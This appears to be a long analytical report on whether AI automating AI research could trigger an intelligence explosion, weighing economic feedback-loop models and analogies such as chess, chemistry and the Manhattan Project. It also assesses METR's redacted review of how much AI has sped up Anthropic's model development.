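The rate of efficiency progress had the most influence on whether an explosion occurred. None of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together would. AI companies could therefore reduce much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion by measuring the rate and publishing it.

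### When a fixed delay ends the acceleration

E can also fall while the loop is running. With λ at 1 and β at 0.8, E would be 1.2 if research consisted entirely of AI labour. But suppose each improvement builds on the last, and 10% of the time it takes is spent waiting for an experiment that can't be sped up. At first, 1% more labour speeds up research by 0.9%, so E is 1.1 and progress accelerates. As AI labour grows, waiting takes up a larger share of the time. Once AI labour has grown 2.25-fold, that share is 20%, E has fallen to 1 and progress no longer accelerates.

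| Share of research time spent waiting at first | Growth in AI labour before acceleration ends |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.25-fold |
| 1% | 25-fold |
| 0.1% | 250-fold |

Progress continues after that, but each doubling takes longer than the last. A delay too small to notice today could therefore determine how far an acceleration goes. The acceleration can last longer if better algorithms also shorten the experiments.

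Chance lowers E only when the time or compute needed to learn each result doesn't shrink. Chance by itself doesn't lower E, for the same reason that it doesn't reduce the benefit of speed in a memoryless search.

Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary accelerations, which they call growth spurts, because AI will help with some parts of model training more than others. For instance, if code already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, improving that code can at most double its speed. After that, progress depends on parts of training where AI may help less.

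Jones's equation assumes that every improvement feeds back at once. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord instead models progress in separate rounds, each lasting a "generation time", the time needed to build a new generation of AI. As with the fixed delay in Chalmers's speed explosion, any minimum generation time limits how many rounds fit before a given date, so capability can't become infinite by then, however much each round adds. Infinite growth in a finite time requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on don't shrink fast enough, because their sum grows without limit.

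Ord's result rules out infinite progress in a finite time, but progress can still accelerate. Suppose each generation takes three months, and successive generations improve AI by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16. After a year, AI is 1,024 times better, and the growth is faster than exponential even though the generation time never changed. This is possible because one generation can include any number of improvements, whereas in the earlier example every improvement had to wait for an experiment. Whether later generations would bring larger gains depends, as before, on the balance between workforce and difficulty.

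Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, puts a limit on the speed of a feedback loop in AI research. He divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research gets harder, and gains amplify themselves if this ratio is above a threshold of one. If the ratio is 2, a small gain in research ability grows at most twofold per development cycle, however fast the work within each cycle goes. A loop that has just crossed the threshold is hard to distinguish from ordinary fast progress. When companies learn from each other's advances, the industry can cross the threshold while each company on its own is still below it, so measurements inside a single company could miss the change.

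## Do the analogies used in the debate hold up?

Estimates of the feedback loop's strength are too rough to show whether it would accelerate progress, so writers on both sides also draw analogies to more familiar cases, such as chess, chemistry and the atomic bomb. Each analogy depends on an assumption about what makes progress hard, which may not be true of AI research.

### Chess ratings, odds and wins

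The computer scientist Ed Felten made the chess argument in 2018 on the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. Since the 1980s, computing power and the performance of chess algorithms had both grown exponentially, yet the ratings of the best programs had risen in almost a straight line. Chess uses Elo ratings, in which a player rated d points above an opponent should score an average of

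1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, with half a point for a draw. A lead of 100 points gives 64%. Programs gained about 50 points a year while computing power doubled every 18 months, so each doubling brought only about 75 points, even with the help of better algorithms.

Felten suggested that designing AI might be similar. If intelligence I grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm,

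dI/dt ∝ ln I,

then after time T it has grown roughly like T ln T, barely faster than a straight line. Going from an intelligence of 10 to 10,000 would only quadruple the pace. He didn't claim to know that machine design works this way, only that it might, which was enough to cast doubt on Good's word "unquestionably".

This argument assumes only that each further gain takes a multiple of the previous effort. Luck and missing data play no part in it, because the rules of chess determine the best move. But ratings measure how well programs play, and designing AI is more like improving the programs. By Felten's account, that work made algorithms exponentially better. Research effort was growing too, and Epoch AI's estimate of r for chess software, which accounts for that growth, is 0.8. If λ is one or below, E would be at least 0.75. A feedback loop would still fade, but much more slowly than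 in Felten's equation, where E is close to zero.

Some readers objected that a straight line in Elo points is exponential growth. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agreed that exponentiating the ratings gives a scale that predicts results equally well. On that scale, chess programs improved by about 33% a year. He preferred ordinary Elo points because chess officials had chosen them long before the debate about AI. One reader replied that we can only rank players by strength, so any number attached to them is arbitrary.

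The choice of scale matters less once a forecaster knows how much each extra point increases research effort. For example, capability could rise in a straight line on Cunningham and colleagues' index even during an explosion, if each point raised research effort enough.

The same advantage can also look modest or overwhelming, depending on how people count it. In 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had taught itself chess, played 100 games against the champion program Stockfish. *Truth from Zero* (2017) reports 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses for AlphaZero. That score of 64 out of 100 corresponds to a rating lead of 100 points, or about two years of progress at the old rate.

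In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern used this effect to argue for large gains. The essay's example is a match between Magnus Carlsen at his peak and the best chess program of 2016, which had a 476-point rating lead. The program would score about 94% per game but win 99.8% of five-game matches. The table extends the calculation to smaller leads and, like Gwern's, ignores draws.

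| Rating lead | Score per game | Chance of winning a 5-game match | Chance of winning a 101-game match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 51% | 53% | 61% |
| 100 points | 64% | 75% | 99.8% |
| 476 points | 94% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |

A small advantage can therefore decide a long contest, which matters if AI companies are racing each other. But it doesn't speed up the field as a whole, because a training method that halves the compute needed for a result does so no matter how good a rival's method is.

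Gwern's point about compounding does apply to research itself. Suppose a project has 20 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins it. A team that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 12% of its projects, and a team at 95% completes 36%. Improving reliability by about 6% therefore nearly triples output, which is far more than a proportional gain. However, going from 95% to perfect reliability would multiply output by only another 2.8, and the gain is smaller when researchers can find a mistake and repeat the step.

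Practical value can follow yet another curve. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4* considers tasks such as image recognition, where the AI's error rate falls exponentially and the human rate stays fixed. Suppose people make errors 5% of the time, and the AI's rate starts at 20% and halves every year. For two years the AI adds nothing, because people are at least as good. In the third year its rate falls to 2.5%, which is half of all the possible improvement over people. Steady progress in the laboratory therefore looks to users like a sudden jump followed by a plateau.

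### Problems that get harder faster than computers improve

Naam compared designing intelligence to computational chemistry in an essay that Gwern quotes, written long before his 2026 calculation about the feedback loop. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, yet modelling molecules is still hard because the work rises steeply with their size. If the work grows as the square of the size, a trillion times the computing power allows a molecule a million times larger. If it grows as the seventh power, the molecule can be only about 50 times larger. If each extra particle doubles the work, the molecule can have only about 40 more particles.

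Naam then supposed that designing an intelligence of level I takes I² units of work. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor of level √2, or about 1.4, which is only 70% of the AI's own level. Gwern objected that the AI could do better by copying itself.

The flaw is that every generation starts again from nothing. Suppose instead that work accumulates, and that an AI of level I does I units of work per year. Then

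d(I²)/dt = I, which gives dI/dt = ½.

If reaching intelligence level I takes Iᵏ units of work, intelligence grows exponentially when k is one and more slowly when k is larger. When k is two, it grows linearly. So in this model, Naam was right that there is no runaway if difficulty rises faster than intelligence, but wrong that each AI would be less intelligent than its designer. If smarter AI also needs less computing power to run, so that more copies can work at once, growth can be exponential even when k is two.

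In Naam's example, scientists know the laws and need no new data, but the exact calculation takes too long. They can often use an approximation instead. Gwern cites the problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities, which notoriously becomes intractable as the number of cities grows. Researchers have nonetheless found a route through 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. AI researchers rarely need an exact optimum either, but they often have no theory to approximate, so they have to experiment.

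In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, Alexander Kruel compared intelligence to a searchlight for "unknown unknowns", discoveries that nobody knows to look for. For an intelligence explosion to occur, the light's reach would have to grow faster than the gaps between discoveries, and Kruel saw no reason to assume that it would. He thought that intelligence, like evolution, relies on dumb luck to find anything genuinely new.

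But a searcher can also walk. Someone who walks at speed v with a lamp that lights the ground for a distance R on each side sweeps an area of 2Rv per hour. If each unit of area holds D discoveries, the searcher makes 2RvD discoveries per hour. When the gaps between discoveries double, D falls to a quarter, and the searcher can compensate by doubling both reach and speed, or by walking four times as fast with the same lamp. Speed therefore helps even when finding anything is a matter of luck. In AI research, however, walking largely corresponds to running experiments, which faster thought alone doesn't speed up.

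The evidence on Kruel's argument is mixed. He asked why no program had taught itself chess from the rules alone, and AlphaZero later did. On the other hand, the AI submissions in TasteVal contained nothing genuinely new, as would be expected if the light showed only what lay near known methods. The human submissions contained nothing genuinely new either.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes, an effect he called the "complexity brake". AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out his argument that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045. In his view, developers would have to understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Companies have since made much progress with the last approach without a detailed theory of the brain, so slow progress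 in neuroscience need not hold them back.

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert revived the complexity brake and applied it to building AI models. He argued that agents are good at improving a single score, but the best researchers make many ideas work together, and users may not find a higher-scoring model more useful. Suppose a change to one part of a system has a 90% chance of leaving each of the other parts unharmed, independently of the rest. With ten other parts, 35% of changes harm nothing, but with 50 only 0.5% do. In either system, a team that tests ten times as many changes still finds ten times as many usable ones. Growing complexity could cancel that gain unless engineers keep the parts from interfering with each other.

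Lambert quotes a passage that supports the brake with the claim that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900 and have declined since. But in the patent counts that Jones used, the US rate fell from about 0.40 per thousand people in 1915 to about 0.17 in 1985, then rose to about 0.57 in 2019. Changes in patent law make the recent rise hard to interpret, and they also make the earlier decline weak evidence about how hard discovery is.

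### Toll booths and atomic bombs

In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare using AI in science to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay. The number of papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by the measures they cite, progress stayed constant or slowed. For example, 90% of the discoveries that won Nobel Prizes in 1970 had appeared in the preceding 20 years, compared with 50% in 2015.

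More traffic can make such a queue much longer. Suppose a booth can serve ten cars a minute and cars arrive at random. If an average of nine arrive each minute, each car spends about a minute waiting and being served. If 9.9 arrive, each car spends about ten minutes.

The toll booth in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument stands largely for scientists' limited attention. Nobody can read everything, so when too many papers are published, readers turn to work that is already famous and new ideas get overlooked. Scientists whose careers depend on how many papers they publish add to the excess. The same record could result from ideas getting harder to find, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this at best a partial explanation, because new fields keep opening up with easy discoveries to make.

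An AI company can test a method by training a model, so it doesn't have to wait for the method to become famous. For such a company, the toll booth in Narayanan and Kapoor's analogy is more likely to be a shortage of chips, or of people to check the agents' work. AI could speed up some of that checking, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support tools that find errors in papers. Their analogy therefore holds where something other than the production of ideas limits progress, but the academic evidence doesn't show how tight that limit is inside a company.

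Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, made a similar comparison, writing that the first atomic bomb would not have arrived in half the time if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast. Linch used this to argue that AI's effect on research is larger than it looks, because if the pace of progress has doubled even though chips and data limit it, AI must have sped up the research work by far more than twofold.

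The Manhattan Project shows that a bottleneck can be stricter than Amdahl's law. By early May 1945, the uranium bomb was ready except for its uranium parts, the last of which were not finished until late July. Design and fuel production ran side by side, so the slower one determined when the bomb was ready. If a design takes 20 months and the fuel takes 24, finishing the design in 10 months saves no time. Design work mattered more for the plutonium bomb, because physicists discovered in 1944 that their simpler design would not work with plutonium from their reactors and had to develop a harder one.

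Chips are like uranium in that factories limit how quickly they become available. But researchers can also find algorithms that need fewer chips, so thinking can affect the pace of AI progress more than it could affect that of the uranium bomb.

Even people who expect an intelligence explosion often assume that gains will be less than proportional. François Chollet, the creator of the programming library Keras, compared improving a brain in an unchanged environment to speeding up only the conveyor belt in a factory. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times as fast might make progress only 50 times as fast. That implies an elasticity of about 0.57, almost the same as the 0.55 in Greenblatt's model. Yudkowsky and Chollet disagree about whether the bottlenecks allow a 50-fold gain or almost none.

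### Would a slower company show what a faster one could do?

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland ask how much a company would lose if its researchers were fewer, slower and less able, and infer how much it would gain from the opposite change. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total compute.

| Company | Staff | Working time | Quality of staff |
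|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | 1 week | Nobody above today's median |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 | 1 year | Like a future leading AI company |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | 50 years | All world-class |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year in which AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's total progress in at most a tenth of the time. By symmetry, AutomatedCorp should be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20 times.

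These gains are large but far from proportional. Greenblatt and Lifland treat the difference in staff numbers as only about a threefold gain at each step, because people working in parallel get in each other's way. Combined with the 50-fold difference in time, this gives about 150 times as much effective labour, before any difference in quality.

A slowdown and a speedup of the same size need not have symmetrical effects. The table uses the production function for labour and compute, with the two equally important at the start and compute held fixed.

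| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Slowdown with a tenth of the labour | Speedup with ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1.8 times | 5.5 times |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.8 | 3.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 5.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 10 times | 1 time (no gain) |

The effects are symmetrical only in the Cobb-Douglas case. In every row, the slowdown multiplied by the speedup equals ten, the factor by which labour changes. With a 150-fold change, a tenfold slowdown would imply a 15-fold speedup, close to Greenblatt and Lifland's guess, but a 50-fold slowdown would imply only a threefold speedup. So in this model, for a given change in labour, a larger slowdown for SlowCorp implies a smaller speedup for AutomatedCorp, which is the reverse of how the thought experiment is meant to work.

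Greenblatt and Lifland anticipated an objection of this kind. They noted that a farmer with a hundredth of the water would grow much less wheat, but one with a hundred times the water wouldn't grow much more. They doubt that AI research is at a point where less of an input would hurt a lot but more would help little, because the compute available to the field rose more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years after AlexNet, an influential 2012 image-recognition network, and extra compute kept helping. They also imagine aliens who have the same chips as people but think 50 times more slowly. The aliens could worry that thinking faster would gain them little, but judging by human experience, they would be wrong.

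The alien analogy shows that there is no special reason to expect returns to run out at human speed. But returns could still diminish steadily, with each further 50-fold speedup adding less than the last.

One commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objected that the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models has not risen ten-million-fold. This number is the input in Whitfill and Wu's second version. Greenblatt replied that a company could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments near that model's scale. In his example, the company would give up a bit over four years' worth of algorithmic progress, which it might soon recover if its research were fast enough.

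Another reader pointed out that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher and wouldn't know how to use them. Today's methods suit today's mix of people and chips. If SlowCorp's mix had always been the norm, researchers would have automated more of their work and designed training runs that finish in a day. Part of SlowCorp's loss therefore comes from the sudden change, and AutomatedCorp wouldn't get a matching gain. If a tenfold slowdown included a threefold loss of this kind, the lack of labour itself would account for a slowdown of only about 3.3 times.

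### What could a falling apple reveal?

The strongest claims about what intelligence can do assume that people waste most of the information they already have. In Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), the stars flicker, sending Earth about four million bits in a month and a half. People there have an average IQ of 140 and spend ten years on each message. They work out the physics of the senders' universe from the first few. Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity as a hypothesis, though perhaps not the leading one, by the third frame.

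He acknowledged that each new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Picking out one of a million equally likely possibilities therefore takes an average of at least about 20 yes-or-no answers. If every test has only a 1% chance of a "yes", its result carries an average of 0.08 bits, and the minimum rises to about 250 tests. A better reasoner can choose more informative tests, but can't extract more information from the results than they contain.

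A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied that the apple video contains almost nothing relevant to gravity. Gravity between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would move each about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's own figure is about a tenth of this, apparently from confusing force with acceleration.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. In the video, the apples fall side by side without moving closer, which seems to count against the idea that masses attract. Explaining the fall by gravity requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as an apple, while a camera on an accelerating spaceship would be a simpler explanation.

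More frames wouldn't help much, because each one mostly repeats the last. To measure the attraction between objects, Henry Cavendish needed heavy balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. titotal also revealed that the essay's pictures of an apple and grass were computer-generated, so they contained no trace of real gravity.

This dispute is partly about what counts as success. Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence would consider the right theory, which takes imagination, while titotal asked whether it would have good reason to believe that theory, which takes suitable data.

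*Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data* cites two real machines to support Yudkowsky. One, from Cornell, found simple physical laws from measurements of moving objects, which shows how much a program can learn from the right data. The other, a robot scientist called Adam, formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them in its own laboratory. Adam supports titotal's position at least as well, because it needed experiments.

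AI companies have far more data than three frames of video, including logs of huge numbers of past experiments. In TasteVal, models used similar records to predict part of what new experiments would show. But the logs cover only what people chose to try. They may contain as little about a method as the video does about gravity if the method works only in very large models and nobody has trained one with it.

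## What has been measured inside and outside AI companies?

Few outsiders have seen an AI company's research records. METR's staff saw some of Anthropic's between August and October 2026, and no other outside group has come as close to measuring a progress multiplier. Most other evidence is about things that are easier to count, such as lines of code or software releases, which can increase a lot without AI improving any faster.

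### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Over eleven weeks, they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

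Anthropic was allowed to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR disclosed that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to avoid helping other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would be the most direct evidence of how a research speedup turns into progress. Readers therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

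METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. METR considered it very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes this as about as much progress by this measure in one year as in the previous two.

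### How firm is the factor of two?

The confidence interval assumes that METR analysed the scores correctly. Other reasonable choices of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations METR offered for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make 1.9 too high. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make 1.4 misleading.

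A single jump can also look like a faster trend. Suppose a company normally gains one point a month, and one unusually good model adds six points at once. The company gains 18 points that year instead of 12, so its pace appears to have risen by half, but the next year it gains 12 again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could reflect a jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. He argued that the unreleased models rule this out. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

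New training methods can make scores rise faster whether or not AI helped to invent them. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models' scores jumped once and then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, well before METR's turning point of October 2025, so the introduction of reasoning models can't easily explain the later acceleration. But another method of similar importance could have arrived by chance in the year METR measured. If discoveries of that size come once a year on average, and independently of each other, there will be two or more in 26% of years.

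One year of scores at one company isn't enough to distinguish a lasting speedup from a run of good luck. Luck is less likely to explain the gains if they came from many small improvements, because good and bad luck tend to average out across them. METR may have seen evidence on this, but it could not publish estimates of algorithmic progress, among other things.

The exact figure matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic counts progress as dramatically accelerated once it reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided AI is a plausible cause. In the public version of an August 2026 document, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa,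 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought the company had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. A measurement with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 cannot show whether the company is above or below two.

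### How much of it did AI cause?

The 1.9 figure compares two periods, whereas a progress multiplier compares progress with what it would have been in the same period without AI. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. On that guess, the progress multiplier would be about 1.7 if AI had contributed nothing in the earlier period.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and thought factors other than AI had probably influenced its start in late 2025. Its reasons for the 80% figure are redacted. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Any contribution AI made therefore came mostly from helping people.

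METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This finding is compatible with very poor returns. A company that needs six times the labour to improve its algorithms 2.4 times as fast gets far less than a proportional gain, but it can keep accelerating as long as labour keeps growing fast enough. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding too, so outsiders can't tell whether METR considered the wait for long experiments, the supply of good ideas, or only chips and data.

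### From progress back to labour

Cotra inferred from the doubling how much labour uplift was needed to produce it. Each of the three steps in her calculation increases the estimate.

Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to triple every year, so that effective compute, their product, grew ninefold. Twice that pace means two ninefold steps a year, or 81-fold growth. If training compute still only triples, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold, which is three triplings a year instead of one. Algorithms must then improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. In general, if overall progress becomes m times as fast, and training compute used to contribute c times as much growth as algorithms on a logarithmic scale, algorithms must improve

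m + c(m − 1)

times as fast. Cotra's own figure for a doubling was about 2.5 to 3, which corresponds to a c between 0.5 and 1. She widened it to 2 to 3 because neither the size of the acceleration nor AI's share of it is certain.

The second step estimates how much labour the speedup in algorithms would require. Cotra assumed a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour and experiment compute matter equally, so labour has to rise by the square of the speedup. Two to three times the pace therefore takes four to nine times the labour.

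Cotra's third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. When algorithms improve faster, researchers use up the easy ideas faster, so they need more and more labour to hold the new pace. Cotra guessed that after several months of this the necessary uplift had reached about ten. The economic model of the feedback loop shows how sensitive that guess is. In one example, r is one, and algorithms and research inputs both used to triple every year. If algorithms now improve twice as fast, the labour needed rises from four times the old trend to ten times in five months. If they improve three times as fast, it rises from nine times to 56 times over the same period. A higher r would make both final figures smaller.

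The production function matters even more. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal starting shares, adding labour alone can at most double the pace of research. Algorithms could then have improved 2.5 times as fast only if experiment compute had also grown faster than before. If METR's estimate is right and compute did not contribute, labour must replace compute more easily than an elasticity of 0.5 implies, at least over the range Anthropic has covered so far.

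Cotra warned that, by simple extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it compounds depends on the strength of the feedback loop, which can't be inferred from a single year's doubling. Cunningham and colleagues put that strength near a threshold of a 15% research gain per index point.

### What the staff say

Anthropic staff informally told colleagues that internal models gave them an uplift of about 12 times. Cotra found this surprisingly close to her estimate of ten, but the agreement is weak support because modest changes to her assumptions would have made that estimate seven or fifty.

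A self-reported uplift can also mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a strict meaning for an earlier claim of a fourfold uplift: AI is as useful to the company as having staff who, without AI, did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful at the time. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

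In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. If Anthropic's staff were thinking of speed and the same ratio applied to them, working 12 times as fast would make their work about six to eight times as valuable. In METR's earlier randomised trial, open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them about 20% slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but nobody has shown that people have become better at judging how much the tools help them.

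In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) gave the company's staff survey little weight for this reason and because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The informal 12 deserves at least as much caution. None of these surveys covers why projects took as long as they did, so they can't show whether the remaining time went on failed ideas, waiting for chips or work that AI doesn't help with.

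### Did more chips do part of the work?

METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but experiment compute is separate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more chips for experiments. Once the growth in experiment compute is counted, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

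He used Greenblatt's Cobb-Douglas function. In that model, the value of one more chip depends only on the ratio of labour to compute. If AI makes researchers four times as productive and chip prices don't change, the company gains by buying chips until it has four times as many. Research then becomes 4^0.55 × 4^0.45 = 4 times as fast, and on a logarithmic scale labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%.

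Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary, divides the 80% of the acceleration that METR credited to AI into 44% for AI and 36% for experiment compute. The remaining 20% is unexplained. So compute explains a large part of the acceleration, though not most of it.

Tadepalli's calculation shows what a company would do if it could buy as many chips as it wanted at a constant price. But chips are scarce, and a company may have to take them from training or from paying customers. He estimated that AI would still get 80% of the credit if the cost of extra compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling, or if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. He thought the second case implausible because companies watch their compute closely.

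Public spending figures don't show whether growth in experiment compute explains an acceleration. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2023 and reached almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But that total includes the cost of serving customers. Steady growth, however fast, also can't explain an acceleration, so experiment compute would have to have grown faster after October 2025 than before. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies divide their compute, which could help if the categories separate experiments from training.

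Part of the disagreement is about how to divide credit for the gain between AI and chips. In the fourfold example, research would be 1.9 times as fast as it was originally with the extra chips but without AI's help, and 2.1 times as fast with AI but without the extra chips, so each seems responsible for about half of the gain. But if the company bought the chips only because AI had made them worth having, AI caused the whole gain. Tadepalli thought METR might have counted this way. Under either method, a limit on experiment compute would slow research a good deal, which matters for policy.

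It also matters when we infer labour from progress. The table is based on the assumptions that labour and compute matter equally in research, that algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally to progress, and that AI caused all of the acceleration. It doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find.

| Overall pace compared with before | Pace of algorithms | Labour uplift needed if experiment compute keeps its old trend | Labour uplift needed if experiment compute rises in step |
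|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 23 times | 4.8 times |

METR's range of estimates therefore fits anything from almost no labour uplift to an uplift of 23 times. An estimate of 1.9 implies a labour uplift of nearly eight times, or nearly three if chips kept up. The staff's figure of 12 fits eight much better than three. If chips had kept up, 12 times the labour would make overall progress about 6.5 times as fast, unless ideas had become much harder to find.

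The interviews suggest that Anthropic ran many more experiments. One researcher quoted by Barlark described being able to "spam 10 ideas" to see which worked, and another was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". When researchers try many ideas and keep the ones that work, as the first described, chance doesn't reduce the benefit of speed as long as there are enough chips to test every idea. The second researcher named compute as a limit, while METR foresaw no significant shortage of compute for experiments in the coming year. Both can be right if Anthropic keeps buying chips. Neither remark shows how many of the ten ideas worked, or whether better thinking could have picked out the good ones beforehand.

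### Eight times as much code

Merged code, which rose eightfold at Anthropic, is a measure of activity. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of their quality.

Kwa asked what the eightfold rise in code would imply if each line were as good as before. In his simplest model, a researcher spends half their time on code and half on everything else, and output is a Cobb-Douglas function of the two. AI multiplies the code by eight and leaves the rest unchanged. The researcher's output then rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

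This estimate barely changes when Kwa varies how easily code can replace other work. If the two are strong complements, extra code is of little use without more thinking, so researchers would spend less of their time coding. To still produce eight times as much code, they would have to code extremely fast, which would free a lot of time for thinking. If code is a good substitute for other work, they would spend nearly all their time coding, and a modest increase in coding speed would be enough to explain the extra code.

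| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.1 times |

Kwa thought the first row implausible because Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5% of their time on code. If coding and the rest of a researcher's job were perfect complements, total code could at most have doubled, since researchers would have no use for more. The eightfold rise is therefore evidence against a hard bottleneck between the two kinds of work. It doesn't measure the bottleneck between research labour and experiment compute, which has its own elasticity.

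AI probably speeds up routine code more than the code that matters most, and Kwa lowered the uplift estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7 to account for this. A bigger worry is that AI makes code longer than it needs to be. In METR's trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase is 4.4-fold rather than eightfold, and the uplift falls to about two. Kwa doubted that extra length explains most of the rise, because code per person went from 2.5 to eight times the old level within two quarters, after AI was already writing most of it. Researchers may also write code that hardly helps their research because it is now quick or fun to write. Kwa's central guess was an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone.

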